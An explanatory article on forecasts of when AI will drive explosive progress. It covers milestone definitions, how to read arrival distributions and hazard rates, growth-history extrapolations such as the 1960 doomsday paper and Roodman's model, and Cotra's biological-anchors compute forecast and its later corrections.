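# When explosive AI progress is forecast, and how the dates set the timing of technological risk

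## What is being forecast, and what a risk curve shows

Forecasts of explosive AI progress are estimates of when artificial intelligence (AI) will become capable enough to sharply speed up AI development, scientific research more broadly, or world economic growth. Forecasters use economic history, trends in computing power, tests of existing systems, mathematical models of AI research and polls of experts. They usually give a year with a probability. People who study catastrophic risks from technology also use these dates, because much of the danger they study would arrive with the breakthrough or shortly after.

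The forecast dates are far apart. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecast in November 2026 that AI able to replace human AI researchers would arrive in 2027. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 the median expert on a large panel gave 2050 as the date for artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2116 for the automation of every human occupation, compared with 2164 the year before.

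Some of this spread comes from disagreement about AI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam argues that data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs inside those companies contradict the forecasts that point to 2027. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. But a good part of the spread arises because forecasters are dating different events.

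### The events, from automated coding to explosive growth

The least demanding event is the arrival of an automated coder. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as an AI for which the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than do without AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) must also do the rest of a researcher's job, including deciding which experiments are worth running. Lifland and colleagues place SAR at roughly the point where a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Companies are unlikely to face either choice in this form, so people may disagree about when each event happened, even afterwards.

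SAR gets so much attention because many forecasters expect an intelligence explosion to begin around that point. In an intelligence explosion, AI improves AI quickly enough that progress keeps accelerating. The *Takeoff Forecast* in the AI Futures Project's AI 2027 scenario focuses on a software-driven version, in which capabilities improve vastly within months or years, mostly because developers use computing power more efficiently and only secondarily because they add more of it.

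AGI is broader than SAR because it includes work outside AI laboratories, and sources set different thresholds for it. The Forecasting Research Institute requires a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system may cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The AI Futures Project has a still stricter milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

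AGI could come before SAR, because a broadly competent system could fall short of the best AI researchers. But most forecasters who use both terms expect SAR first and AGI not long after. The AI blogger Zvi argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that whoever has a SAR can use it to build better AI, and so gets to TED-AI quickly. Lifland and colleagues put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%.

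The definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) does not exempt physical work. The term comes from surveys of AI researchers that the research group AI Impacts has conducted since 2016, and it means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The surveys ask separately about full automation of labour, when unaided machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Because an occupation consists of tasks, one would expect full automation to come no later than HLMI.

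Researchers instead expect the automation of all occupations to come much later than HLMI. In the latest survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the median forecast was 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for all occupations, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. AI Impacts says it is unclear why the gap is so large. Sarma and colleagues say full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain a delay. But that reading fits badly with the questionnaire, because AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asks respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. A likelier explanation is that respondents picture different things when asked about "tasks" and "occupations". Sarma and colleagues report that a question's framing can shift the answer by ten to fifteen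 years even when the definition stays the same.

Some forecasters define the event by its effects instead. Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Explosive growth means world output growing by about 30% a year or more, ten times the recent rate. At 3% a year output doubles in about 23 years, and at 30% in a little over two and a half. Explosive growth is the most demanding event in one respect, because it also requires firms to adopt capable AI and the supply of power, machines and materials to keep up. It could still come before full automation, if output grew that fast while people still worked in some occupations.

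Someone interested in danger may want a different date. Zvi distinguishes between when an AI system has particular capabilities, when it affects the physical world, when human decisions can no longer change the outcome, when AI is visibly in charge, and when everyone is dead. These could be years apart or very close together.

### How to read an arrival distribution

An arrival distribution is a forecaster's set of probabilities for every possible date of the breakthrough, including the possibility that it never comes. Suppose that someone divides up their probability like this (the numbers are invented):

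- 1% for each year from 2027 to 2029, which makes 3%
- 3% for each year from 2030 to 2034, which makes 15%
- 2% for each year from 2035 to 2050, which makes 32%
- 0.6% for each year from 2051 to 2100, which makes 30%
- 20% for "after 2100 or never"

The first three lines add up to 50%, so the median, the date by which arrival is as likely as not, is the end of 2050. The most likely single year (the mode) is in the early 2030s, because no year outside that period gets as much as 3%. The median is later because each of those years is only slightly more likely than the years around it, and the later dates together are more likely than the early 2030s combined. The same person could therefore name 2032 as one of the most likely years and also give an 82% chance that nothing happens before 2035.

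Headlines can easily get this wrong. The AI Futures Project wrote *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* after press stories that it believed contained substantial errors. The piece lists the modal year and the median arrival date separately for each forecast.

Real forecasts also tend to stretch further after the median than before it. Assuming AGI comes this century, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts give a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The quarter of probability just after the median therefore covers 15 years, compared with 11 for the quarter just before it. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project adjusted his forecast for the automated coder in a similar way. The group's model gave him 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, which felt too confident to him, so he lowered the figures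 to 60% and 80%. This kept his median before 2030 but put a fifth of his probability after 2034.

A median can also be taken across people. The panel's 2050 is the middle expert's answer, which is itself the midpoint of that expert's own distribution. AI Impacts instead publishes a combined curve. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, gives HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that each respondent supplies only three pairs of year and probability for a milestone. Analysts therefore have to fit a continuous curve to each person's answers and then merge the curves, and both steps involve judgement.

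The chance of "never" needs particular care, because some medians leave it out. In the invented example, 80% of the probability falls before 2101. If the forecaster reports only the median *given* arrival by 2100, the relevant halfway point is 40%, which comes at the end of 2045, five years earlier than the true median. The Forecasting Research Institute's figure is of this conditional kind. Its median expert gives an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 is the median date if they do. Multiplying the two gives about a 40% chance by 2050, and a straight line between the published points puts the unconditional median at around 2057. (This is rough, since the two medians need not belong to the same expert.)

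Other forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown. Lifland and colleagues expect SAR in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and in August the AI Futures Project had said that its forecasts hold if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. It admitted that it had not been clear about this before. This condition can change a forecast considerably. Suppose a forecaster gives SAR a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 without a slowdown, and sees a one-in-three chance of a slowdown that would delay it past 2027. The overall chance of SAR by the end of 2027 is then 0.6 × 2/3, or 40%, so the median falls after 2027. The surveys are also conditional, on science continuing without disruption.

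Some dates are not medians, because people can prepare for a date without thinking it the most likely. Shah and colleagues find it "plausible" that powerful AI will exist by 2030, and they want safety measures that developers could put in place quickly in case it does. A commenter on *Broad Timelines*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, argues that most people should focus on the early part of a broad distribution, because early arrival is riskier and a world that has changed less is easier to plan for. Zvi wants plans that work if the crucial events come in 2027 and remain viable if they do not.

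### Eight forecasts side by side

The table lists some of the main forecasts in order of median. The automated coder has a later date than SAR, even though it is an easier milestone, because the forecasts come from different months. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by November the whole group had changed its forecasts again.

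| Published | Source | Event | Median | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | SAR, with no deliberate slowdown | 2027 | Models and trends in AI research |
| April 2026 | AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo) | Automated coder | mid-2028 | Model and personal judgement |
| September 2026 | AI Impacts, as given by Portfolio | HLMI | 2042 | Survey of 1,580 researchers, December 2024 |
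| January 2024 | *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | HLMI | 2047 | Survey of 2,778 researchers, October 2023 |
| June 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute | AGI, if before 2100 | 2047 | Superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) |
| June 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute | AGI, if before 2100 | 2050 | Expert panel |
| September 2026 | AI Impacts, as given by Portfolio | Full automation of all occupations | 2098 | Survey of 1,580 researchers, December 2024 |
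| January 2024 | AI Impacts, as given by Sarma and colleagues | Full automation of all occupations | 2116 | Survey of 2,778 researchers, October 2023 |

### Hazard rate and cumulative risk

To forecast danger as well as the date of the breakthrough, forecasters need a risk curve, which plots risk against time or against the level of technology. The curve can show either the hazard rate or cumulative risk, which look quite different when plotted. The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Cumulative risk is the chance that it happens by a given date.

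*Survivorship curves and existential risk*, a short internal paper from the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, applies to humanity the mathematics of the survival curves that demographers draw for individuals. S(t) is the probability that humanity survives to time t. Cumulative risk is 1 − S(t), and the hazard rate is −S′(t)/S(t), the rate at which the survival curve is falling divided by its current height. When the hazard rate is a constant λ, survival decays exponentially, with S(t) = e^(−λt).

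Yearly risks do not simply add up, because each year's risk applies only to worlds that survived the earlier years. At a risk of 1% a year, the chance of surviving 50 years is 0.99 to the 50th power, or about 0.605, so the cumulative risk is about 39.5%, not 50%.

Cumulative risk can never fall, because a catastrophe that has happened by one year has also happened by every later year. A claim that risk will "peak" in the 2030s must therefore be about the hazard rate, and the cumulative curve is steepest around that peak. Cumulative risk also doesn't have to approach 100%. If the hazard rate starts at 1% and then falls by a tenth every year, cumulative risk levels off at about 9.5%.

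Arrival dates also have a hazard rate, which is the chance of arrival in a given year if the breakthrough has not come before then. In the invented distribution above, 2032 has a 3% probability and 2050 only 2%. But if no breakthrough has come by the start of 2050, 48% of the original probability is ruled out, so the hazard rate for that year is 2/52, or about 3.8%. The rate for 2032 is 3/91, or about 3.3%. The most likely year as seen from today is therefore not the year with the highest hazard rate.

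A state risk lasts as long as some condition does, so the total risk grows with time. Asteroids and supernovas are natural examples, and a dangerous technology that stays in the world can add to this background risk. Humanity faces a transition risk once, while passing from one condition to another, such as when it first hands important decisions to AI systems more capable than people. On a survival curve, a state risk appears as a steady downward slope and a transition risk as a sudden drop.

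In a simple example, the background risk of catastrophe is 0.1% a year from 2027 onwards, and a single transition carries a further 10% chance of catastrophe. If the transition happens in 2030, cumulative risk by the end of 2050 is about 12%. If it happens in 2060, the 2050 figure is about 2.4%. By the end of 2100, cumulative risk is about 16% in both cases. When the transition date is unknown, the 10% risk is spread across the possible dates, so the curve changes more gradually but by the same total amount. The date makes no difference to the final figure as long as it changes neither the 10% nor the background risk, which is a strong assumption. A later transition would be better if waiting made it safer, but if the transition lowered the background risk, that would be a reason to want it sooner.

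## Forecasts from the history of economic growth

World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while its earliest doublings probably took thousands of years, as Roodman notes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). The bigger the economy has become, the faster it has tended to grow. Some forecasters have fitted a curve to this record and extended it to get a date for an economic explosion. This method requires no knowledge of AI.

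### Why accelerating growth has an end date

If something of size y grows at a constant rate a, then dy/dt = a·y, and its size after t years is y₀·e^(at), where y₀ is the starting size. The size eventually becomes enormous but is finite on every date. Each doubling takes as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings would take forever.

Now suppose that the growth rate rises with size, so that it equals a·y^b for some positive b. Then:

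dy/dt = a·y^(1+b)

Dividing both sides by y^(1+b) and integrating gives:

y^(−b) = y₀^(−b) − a·b·t

The right-hand side falls steadily and reaches zero at t = 1/(a·b·y₀^b). Since y^(−b) can be zero only if y is infinite, this is the date of the explosion. This kind of growth is called hyperbolic.

Since a·y₀^b is the initial growth rate, the time left is 1 divided by (b × the initial growth rate). With b = 1 and growth starting at 2% a year, 50 years remain. The first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5, and the next 6.25, so infinitely many doublings fit into the 50 years.

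### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) applied this equation to world population in *Doomsday*. Population models usually assume that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. The three researchers argued that humans are different because they communicate, so a larger population can cooperate better against nature and should grow faster.

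"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. With b very close to 1, the curve typically came within about 7% of the estimates. It reached infinity in 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years. The decimal corresponds to mid-November, and the paper named Friday the 13th. It also calculated that Napoleon could have predicted the date to within 30 years.

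The day has now passed. The curve implied more than 25 billion people by 2020, but the United Nations estimate for 2024 was about 8.2 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026). Population growth peaked in the 1960s. Roodman puts the peak at 2.1% a year in 1968, while IBTimes UK cites 2.3% for 1963. The UN now expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084 and then fall, according to *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), an article in the Hungarian outlet Origo.

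For over thirty years, though, the forecast looked good. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says that the population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, while IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) says that it began to fall behind in about 1993. By then the growth rate had been falling for 25 years. In 1968 the population was growing by 2.1%, faster than the roughly 1.7% the curve required, and the lead it was building took years to disappear. Anyone who checked only population size would have noticed the problem very late.

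The forecast failed because the link it assumed between resources and births did not hold. Origo explains that population had grown because medicine, hygiene and better food supplies kept more children alive. Once more children survived, families chose to have fewer, helped by contraception and city life. Von Foerster and colleagues had called for the birth rate to be cut by about half, and it is now slightly below half its 1960 level. They stated that their forecast depended on growth continuing as before, and Roodman thinks they chose the date tongue in cheek.

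Even so, the error range is a useful warning. The 5.5 years covered only the uncertainty about where the curve would end, assuming it was the right curve. It left out the chance that people would start to behave differently, and nothing in two thousand years of closely fitting data suggested that they would.

### Moving from population to output

Economic output might be better to extrapolate than population, because it can keep rising when families get smaller. But the forecast date depends heavily on the data and method. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, found that the best-fitting hyperbolic curve for world output went to infinity in 2004. Johansen and Sornette (2000), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, put the date for both population and output at 2052, give or take ten years.

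The most careful attempt is *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), by David Roodman, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. His data run from 10,000 BC, when he puts world output at $1.6 billion (4 million people living on $400 a year each), to 2019, when it was $73.6 trillion. The oldest figures are rough, but when Roodman shifted them up or down to allow for this, the median explosion date stayed between 2043 and 2050.

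Roodman's model adds chance to the hyperbolic equation. Informally, the growth rate is s·y^B + δ plus a random shock, where s reflects how much output people reinvest and δ covers growth or decay that does not depend on size. A shock can have lasting effects. For example, an ancient epidemic could delay later inventions by centuries. He fitted the model to the data and simulated thousands of alternative histories.

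The fitted value of B is 0.55. When the model starts from output in 2019, its median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. The probability that an explosion never happens came out at about 1 in 10^69, although Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make an explosion merely possible. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) reports that the model's median date for the first year of 30% growth is 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065.

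A probability like 1 in 10^69 only makes sense inside the model. The chance that the model is wrong is vastly larger, and recent growth suggests that it is missing something. Since 1960, output has come in lower and lower within the range that the model implies. A smooth curve with B = 0.55 that ends in 2047 would have had the economy growing by about 6.5% in 2019, whereas growth since 2000 had averaged about 3.7%. If one puts that actual rate into the formula for the time left, the explosion moves to the late 2060s. (This ignores the random shocks, so it is only a rough check.)

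The forecast date has also moved later almost as fast as time has passed. Using data only up to 2000, Roodman's model gave a median of 2031. With nineteen more years of data, the median was 2047.

Other versions of the model give median explosion dates of 2041 and 2060 for output, and 2175 for population alone. When the model is applied to output per person, the typical simulated history explodes by 6600 BC, which is a good reason not to use it to forecast output per person.

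Roodman does not believe output can become infinite, because new inventions take time to spread and the Earth receives a limited flow of usable energy. When he added exhaustible natural resources to a related model, output shot up and then collapsed to zero. He concludes that the economy is unstable in the long run and could explode or collapse, and that AI is the most plausible cause of an explosion.

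### Smooth acceleration or a few big jumps

Hanson, an economist, thinks the economy grows at a roughly constant rate for a very long time until a faster way of growing takes over, rather than following a smooth curve. He fitted this model to 54 estimates of world output covering two million years. In his preferred version, output doubles every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. (The last figure is shorter than the actual doubling time at the time, about 15 years, because the model treats the change to industry as still under way.) The model's average error was 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbolic curve.

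Output grew about 250 times faster under farming than under hunting, and about 140 times faster under industry than under farming. If the growth rate next jumps by a similar factor, output would double every one to two and a half weeks.

Hanson's dates are much less certain. If the next jump comes after output has grown by as much as it did under hunting or farming, it should have happened in 1976 or 1996. Measuring the length of each mode differently gives 2067 or 2075. He also tested the preferred model on data that stopped in 1900, and it put the change to industry at about 2060 instead of 2020, though it got the new growth rate almost exactly right. Two past jumps are very little evidence, and in the abstract of the final version Hanson claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century.

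Smooth acceleration would give much more warning than a jump. Smooth acceleration towards 2047 should already be visible, so the slow growth of recent decades is evidence against it, but much weaker evidence against a jump. In one of Hanson's illustrations, the new mode barely affects growth in 2041, but by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

There is some historical evidence for each view. Davidson cites a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer, which compared five regions that had been cut off from each other. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BC, as one would expect if more people produce more ideas. Eurasia also had better plants and animals to domesticate, which may explain part of this. But output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of what Roodman's model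 predicts from earlier data, so the industrial revolution looks like a break from the earlier trend. Davidson thinks the feedback from people to ideas was important, but that something else also changed around that time.

This is hard to settle with statistics. A commenter on Ben Garfinkel's paper *Does economic history point toward a singularity* complains that hardly anyone in this literature has a systematic way to measure how well a curve fits.

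### How AI could restart the acceleration

Davidson, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, tries to explain why growth accelerated and then stopped accelerating. Any number of people can use the same idea at once, so if the world doubles its workers, factories and machines, it can make twice as much with the ideas it already has. If its technology also becomes twice as productive, it makes four times as much. It then has four times as much to reinvest, so the next round of growth is faster.

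For most of history, part of that extra output fed more people, who had more ideas. From about 1880, people in the richest countries responded to higher incomes by having fewer children. More output no longer led to more people, which ended the feedback loop. Output per person in the leading economies has grown by roughly 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of acceleration.

AI could repair the loop. Suppose that a company built robots able to do every job more cheaply than a human. Society could then spend its output on more robots, which would produce more and have more ideas, which would pay for still more robots. Growth would accelerate again for the same reason as before 1880. Many standard growth models give this result if one assumes that machines can substitute well enough for workers, including models that economists designed to explain steady growth. (A narrower loop, in which AI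 speeds up only AI research, could begin sooner.)

This account explains the slowdown that Roodman's model did not predict, but it also removes most of the reason to believe the model's date of 2047. If growth stopped accelerating because the feedback loop broke, the old curve applies again only once AI can replace human workers. The history of growth may then help predict what would follow such AI, but estimating when it will arrive requires other evidence.

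Davidson puts the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at a bit more than 10%. He gives more than a 30% chance that sufficiently capable AI arrives early enough this century, and more than a one-in-three chance that explosive growth follows if it does. He also thinks it quite plausible that growth will slow down. He is about 75% confident that the steady growth of the last century came from a growing population, which supplied a growing number of researchers. The UN expects population growth to slow sharply. Without AI, that would mean fewer new researchers and slower progress, which is a reason to expect stagnation if AI falls short. If AI is capable enough, AI workers could make up for the missing people.

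### Objections to explosive growth

Economists have good evidence that ideas are getting harder to find, since the number of researchers has had to grow exponentially just to keep technology improving at a steady rate. Davidson replies that the models already include this. If AI systems can do research, the research workforce grows with output, and at plausible parameter values it grows fast enough to more than offset the increasing difficulty. This is a decent reply if AI can replace researchers in all research tasks, but it has little bearing on AI that only helps them.

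Bottlenecks are a more serious problem. In a 2017 model by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, a single essential task that nobody can automate is enough to prevent explosive growth. If every product needed some human work of this kind, and that work took up 10% of all labour today, moving every worker into it would raise output only tenfold, even if machines did everything else for free. A tenfold rise is still almost nine years of growth at 30% a year. A bottleneck can therefore limit how far an explosion goes without preventing it from starting, and Davidson likewise expects that partial automation could raise growth for a while. How long the boost lasts depends on how much essential work is left for humans.

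Other bottlenecks include mining and moving materials, running experiments, regulation, and the time people need to adapt. Davidson puts the chance that some bottleneck keeps growth below 30% at under half, though he says he spent very little time on the question. He points out that China's economy grew by an average of 9.5% a year from 1979 to 2018, and that people would have huge incentives to remove bottlenecks. But China was catching up with technology that already existed elsewhere, so its growth is weaker evidence of how fast an economy can grow when it has to invent new technology.

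World growth of 0.3% a year was unprecedented in about 1400, and so was 3% shortly after 1900, so the lack of precedent for 30% is a less convincing objection. The economist William Nordhaus searched economic data for early signs of an explosion and found none. Davidson gives this more weight, and in 2021 he took it as a reason to doubt that explosive growth would come within about twenty years.

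Most economists do not expect explosive growth. In the survey that Davidson found most useful, every expert was 90% sure that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year up to 2100. But the experts received data only for the twentieth century and were not asked about explosive growth, so it is unclear whether they had considered the argument for it and rejected it.

### A date from the record of past research

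Davidson cites several estimates of when AI might be capable enough, and they disagree widely. A survey of AI researchers implied a chance of about 30% or 60% by 2080, depending on the wording of the question. A forecast based on computing power gave about 70%, and Davidson's own earlier report gave only about 15%.

That report uses what he calls semi-informative priors. These are the probabilities someone should assign if they knew roughly how often comparable research efforts succeed, when AI research began, and that it has not yet reached its goal, but knew nothing about how well current systems work.

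In a simple version, each year of research is one attempt, with the same unknown chance of success every time. Suppose, for illustration, that the attempts began in 1956 and that the chance of success in the first year, estimated from past research programmes, was 1 in 300. After n failed years, the estimated chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 300). By the end of 2020, after 65 failures, it is 1 in 365. The probability that the next k years also fail is 364/(364 + k). This gives a 14% chance of success by 2080, close to Davidson's figure, and 18% by 2100. The median date is 2384.

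Much of the probability falls after 2100 because the estimated yearly chance of success starts low and drops with each failed year, since failure is evidence that the problem is hard. If the chance were known to be 1 in 365 every year, the probability of no success after another thousand years would be only 6%. When the estimate falls with each failure, that probability is 27%.

The simple version's weakness is that it counts a year in which AI improves enormously but falls short of the goal as one failure, the same as a year in which nothing happens. Counting attempts by the number of researchers or the amount of computing power, rather than by years, would make the forecast dates earlier, because both have grown quickly and far more of the attempts would fall in the near future.

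## Forecasts from computing power and algorithmic progress

Forecasters can also derive a date more directly from computing power. They estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI and work out when a developer could afford that much. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known forecast of this kind in 2020.

### From a computing requirement to a date

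Training a modern AI model takes a huge number of arithmetic operations, called floating-point operations (FLOP), which gradually adjust the model until it performs well. According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, training GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP.

The forecast has four steps:

1. Estimate R, the number of FLOP needed to train the AI with the algorithms of some base year.
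2. Project S(t), the number of dollars a developer will spend on the largest training run in year t.
3. Project P(t), the number of FLOP a dollar will buy.
4. Project A(t), the gain from better algorithms. If A is 10, training takes a tenth of the computation that it would have taken in the base year.

Effective compute is the product of the last three:

C(t) = S(t) × P(t) × A(t)

The forecast date is the first year in which effective compute, C(t), reaches the requirement, R. If effective compute starts at C₀ and multiplies by g every year, that takes log(R/C₀) / log(g) years. Because of the logarithms, errors in R change the date fairly little when growth is fast. At 10x a year, a requirement a thousand times larger delays the date by only three years.

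In its 2022 guide to Cotra's work, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives several reasons for concentrating on computation. Researchers proposed many of today's successful methods decades ago, but the methods performed well only once there was enough computation to run them. Larger training runs also improve models in a fairly regular way. And computation is easy to measure, whereas data and algorithms have no standard unit.

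The method works only if capability rises fairly smoothly with effective compute. Shah and colleagues make a similar assumption in their safety plan for Google DeepMind. They expect no large jumps in general capability as long as inputs such as computation and research effort grow gradually, though they allow that those inputs could grow very quickly.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Nobody knows R, because nobody has trained a transformative AI. Cotra used the human brain as evidence that general intelligence is possible, and asked how much computation it took to "train" the brain. Training could mean the learning a person does while growing up, or all of the evolution that produced the brain. She weighted six answers, called biological anchors. The table uses Epoch AI's figures, and each requirement is the middle of a wide range.

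| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | FLOP needed with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | Brain's processing power, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
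| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within about 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 creatures were alive at any time and that the average one had the processing power of a nematode worm. She first estimated the lifetime anchor at about 10^27 FLOP, but then raised it and gave it little weight. She did so because human technology is usually less efficient than its natural counterpart, and because such a low figure would have implied a good chance that AlphaStar, an AI that plays a video game, had already used enough computation to be transformative.

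The three neural network anchors receive most of the weight in the forecast. They assume that the AI needs about as much processing power as the brain, and as many parameters (the values that training adjusts) as a neural network of that power normally has. More parameters require more training examples. The computation needed for training is roughly the number of examples times the length of each example times the computation per unit of length.

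The length of an example depends on what Cotra calls the effective horizon, the amount of data needed to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. This is clear almost at once if the task is to predict the next word, but might take months if the task is to run a company. Cotra considered horizons from one second to a billion seconds of human-equivalent experience, and called the horizon the biggest uncertainty in her forecast.

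She then projected what developers could afford. She expected spending on the largest training run to rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen by a factor of a million. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, until they had reduced it by a factor of between 100 and 100,000.

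These assumptions gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 15% by 2036, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050. The chance rises by 39 percentage points between 2030 and 2050 but by only 31 points between 2050 and 2100, largely because spending, prices and algorithms approach their limits.

The dates are for when a developer could afford the training run, so building the system and putting it to use would come later. Cotra thought the model overstated the chance of very early dates, because it left out unforeseen obstacles such as regulation, and understated the chance of late ones, because researchers would eventually find other routes to transformative AI. Cotra (2020), in *Draft report on AI timelines*, warned that the numbers were "very much in flux".

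### Her revision in 2022

Two years later, Cotra moved her median to about 2040, with a 15% probability by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had earlier pictured a system able to do almost everything a remote worker can, especially in science. She changed her forecast mainly because she now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, since the resulting systems could soon automate the rest. AI research also seemed easier to learn from quick feedback, which made the short-horizon anchor more plausible.

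She also found that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had estimated. The growth she had projected would make up that difference in only about two and a half years.

The hazard rate in the new forecast drops oddly around 2040. If transformative AI has not arrived by 2036, the rate is about 6% a year until 2040 and about 2% a year in the 2040s. Cotra defended some drop of this kind, arguing that spending was rising quickly in 2022 because it started from a low level, and that by the 2040s or 2050s developers would be spending tens of billions of dollars on training and would struggle to keep increasing that. But a drop around 2040 in particular makes sense only if one is fairly sure that growth will slow then.

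### Criticisms of the anchors

The anchors are easy to criticise because the weights are personal judgements and nobody expects developers to build AI by simulating hundreds of millions of years of evolution, starting with worms. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* recounts that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expected AI sooner. He rejected the whole method because he did not trust the anchors and thought that a new way of building AI would probably make the calculation irrelevant.

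Holden Karnofsky accepts most of the specific criticisms, but argues in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (Cold Takes) that the method is still useful for setting limits on AI timelines. The evolution anchor makes more sense as an upper bound, because evolution searched more or less blindly and human engineers should be able to manage with less computation.

However, a limit on the computation needed sets a limit on the date only if that computation becomes affordable. Cotra estimated that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020. After a millionfold improvement, a trillion dollars would buy 10^35 FLOP. The evolution anchor would still require about 10^36 FLOP after every algorithmic gain she allowed for, so on her assumptions even a trillion-dollar training run would fall short.

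The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model mostly amounted to an assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, and that a few weakly supported inputs determined the answer. He singled out algorithmic progress, on which Cotra admitted having done "very little research".

Cotra's main source on algorithmic progress was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown on image recognition. They retrained newer models until each matched AlexNet, a well-known model from 2012. By 2019, matching AlexNet took 44 times less computation than in 2012, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months, a gain of 1.7x a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, about 1.3x a year, because researchers cannot directly test improvements on a system that does not exist yet.

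### What the retrospectives found

The actual gain has been about 3x a year, according to the Epoch AI data that Astral Codex Ten uses. Researchers have since found that measured progress varies by a factor of ten depending on the difficulty of the task. By 2019, matching AlexNet was an easy task with little room for improvement, while the most advanced AI still had plenty. Most of the error came from the image-recognition figure, and Cotra's downward adjustment added to it.

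Computation has also grown faster than Cotra expected. Her assumptions for the years after 2025 imply that it grows about 1.9x a year, before any gain from algorithms. Epoch AI's figure is 3.6x, or 10.7x with algorithms included. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra expected a total of 3.6x with algorithms included, but her own inputs multiply to about 2.5x.

By a rough calculation, going from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP in 2020 to the medium-horizon anchor of 3 × 10^34 takes about 29 years at 2.5x a year, which gives 2049, close to her published median. Correcting only the algorithmic gain to 3x moves the date to about 2035. At 10.7x a year, the date is 2031.

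In 2025, John Crox made a similar correction to Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, which extends Cotra's approach to include AI's own contribution to research. The correction moved the forecast from about 2040 to about 2030. Epoch AI's numbers alone moved it only to late 2034, although Astral Codex Ten attributes the change to them. The rest of the change came from a higher estimate of how much AI research the systems of 2024 could already automate, which is much harder to measure.

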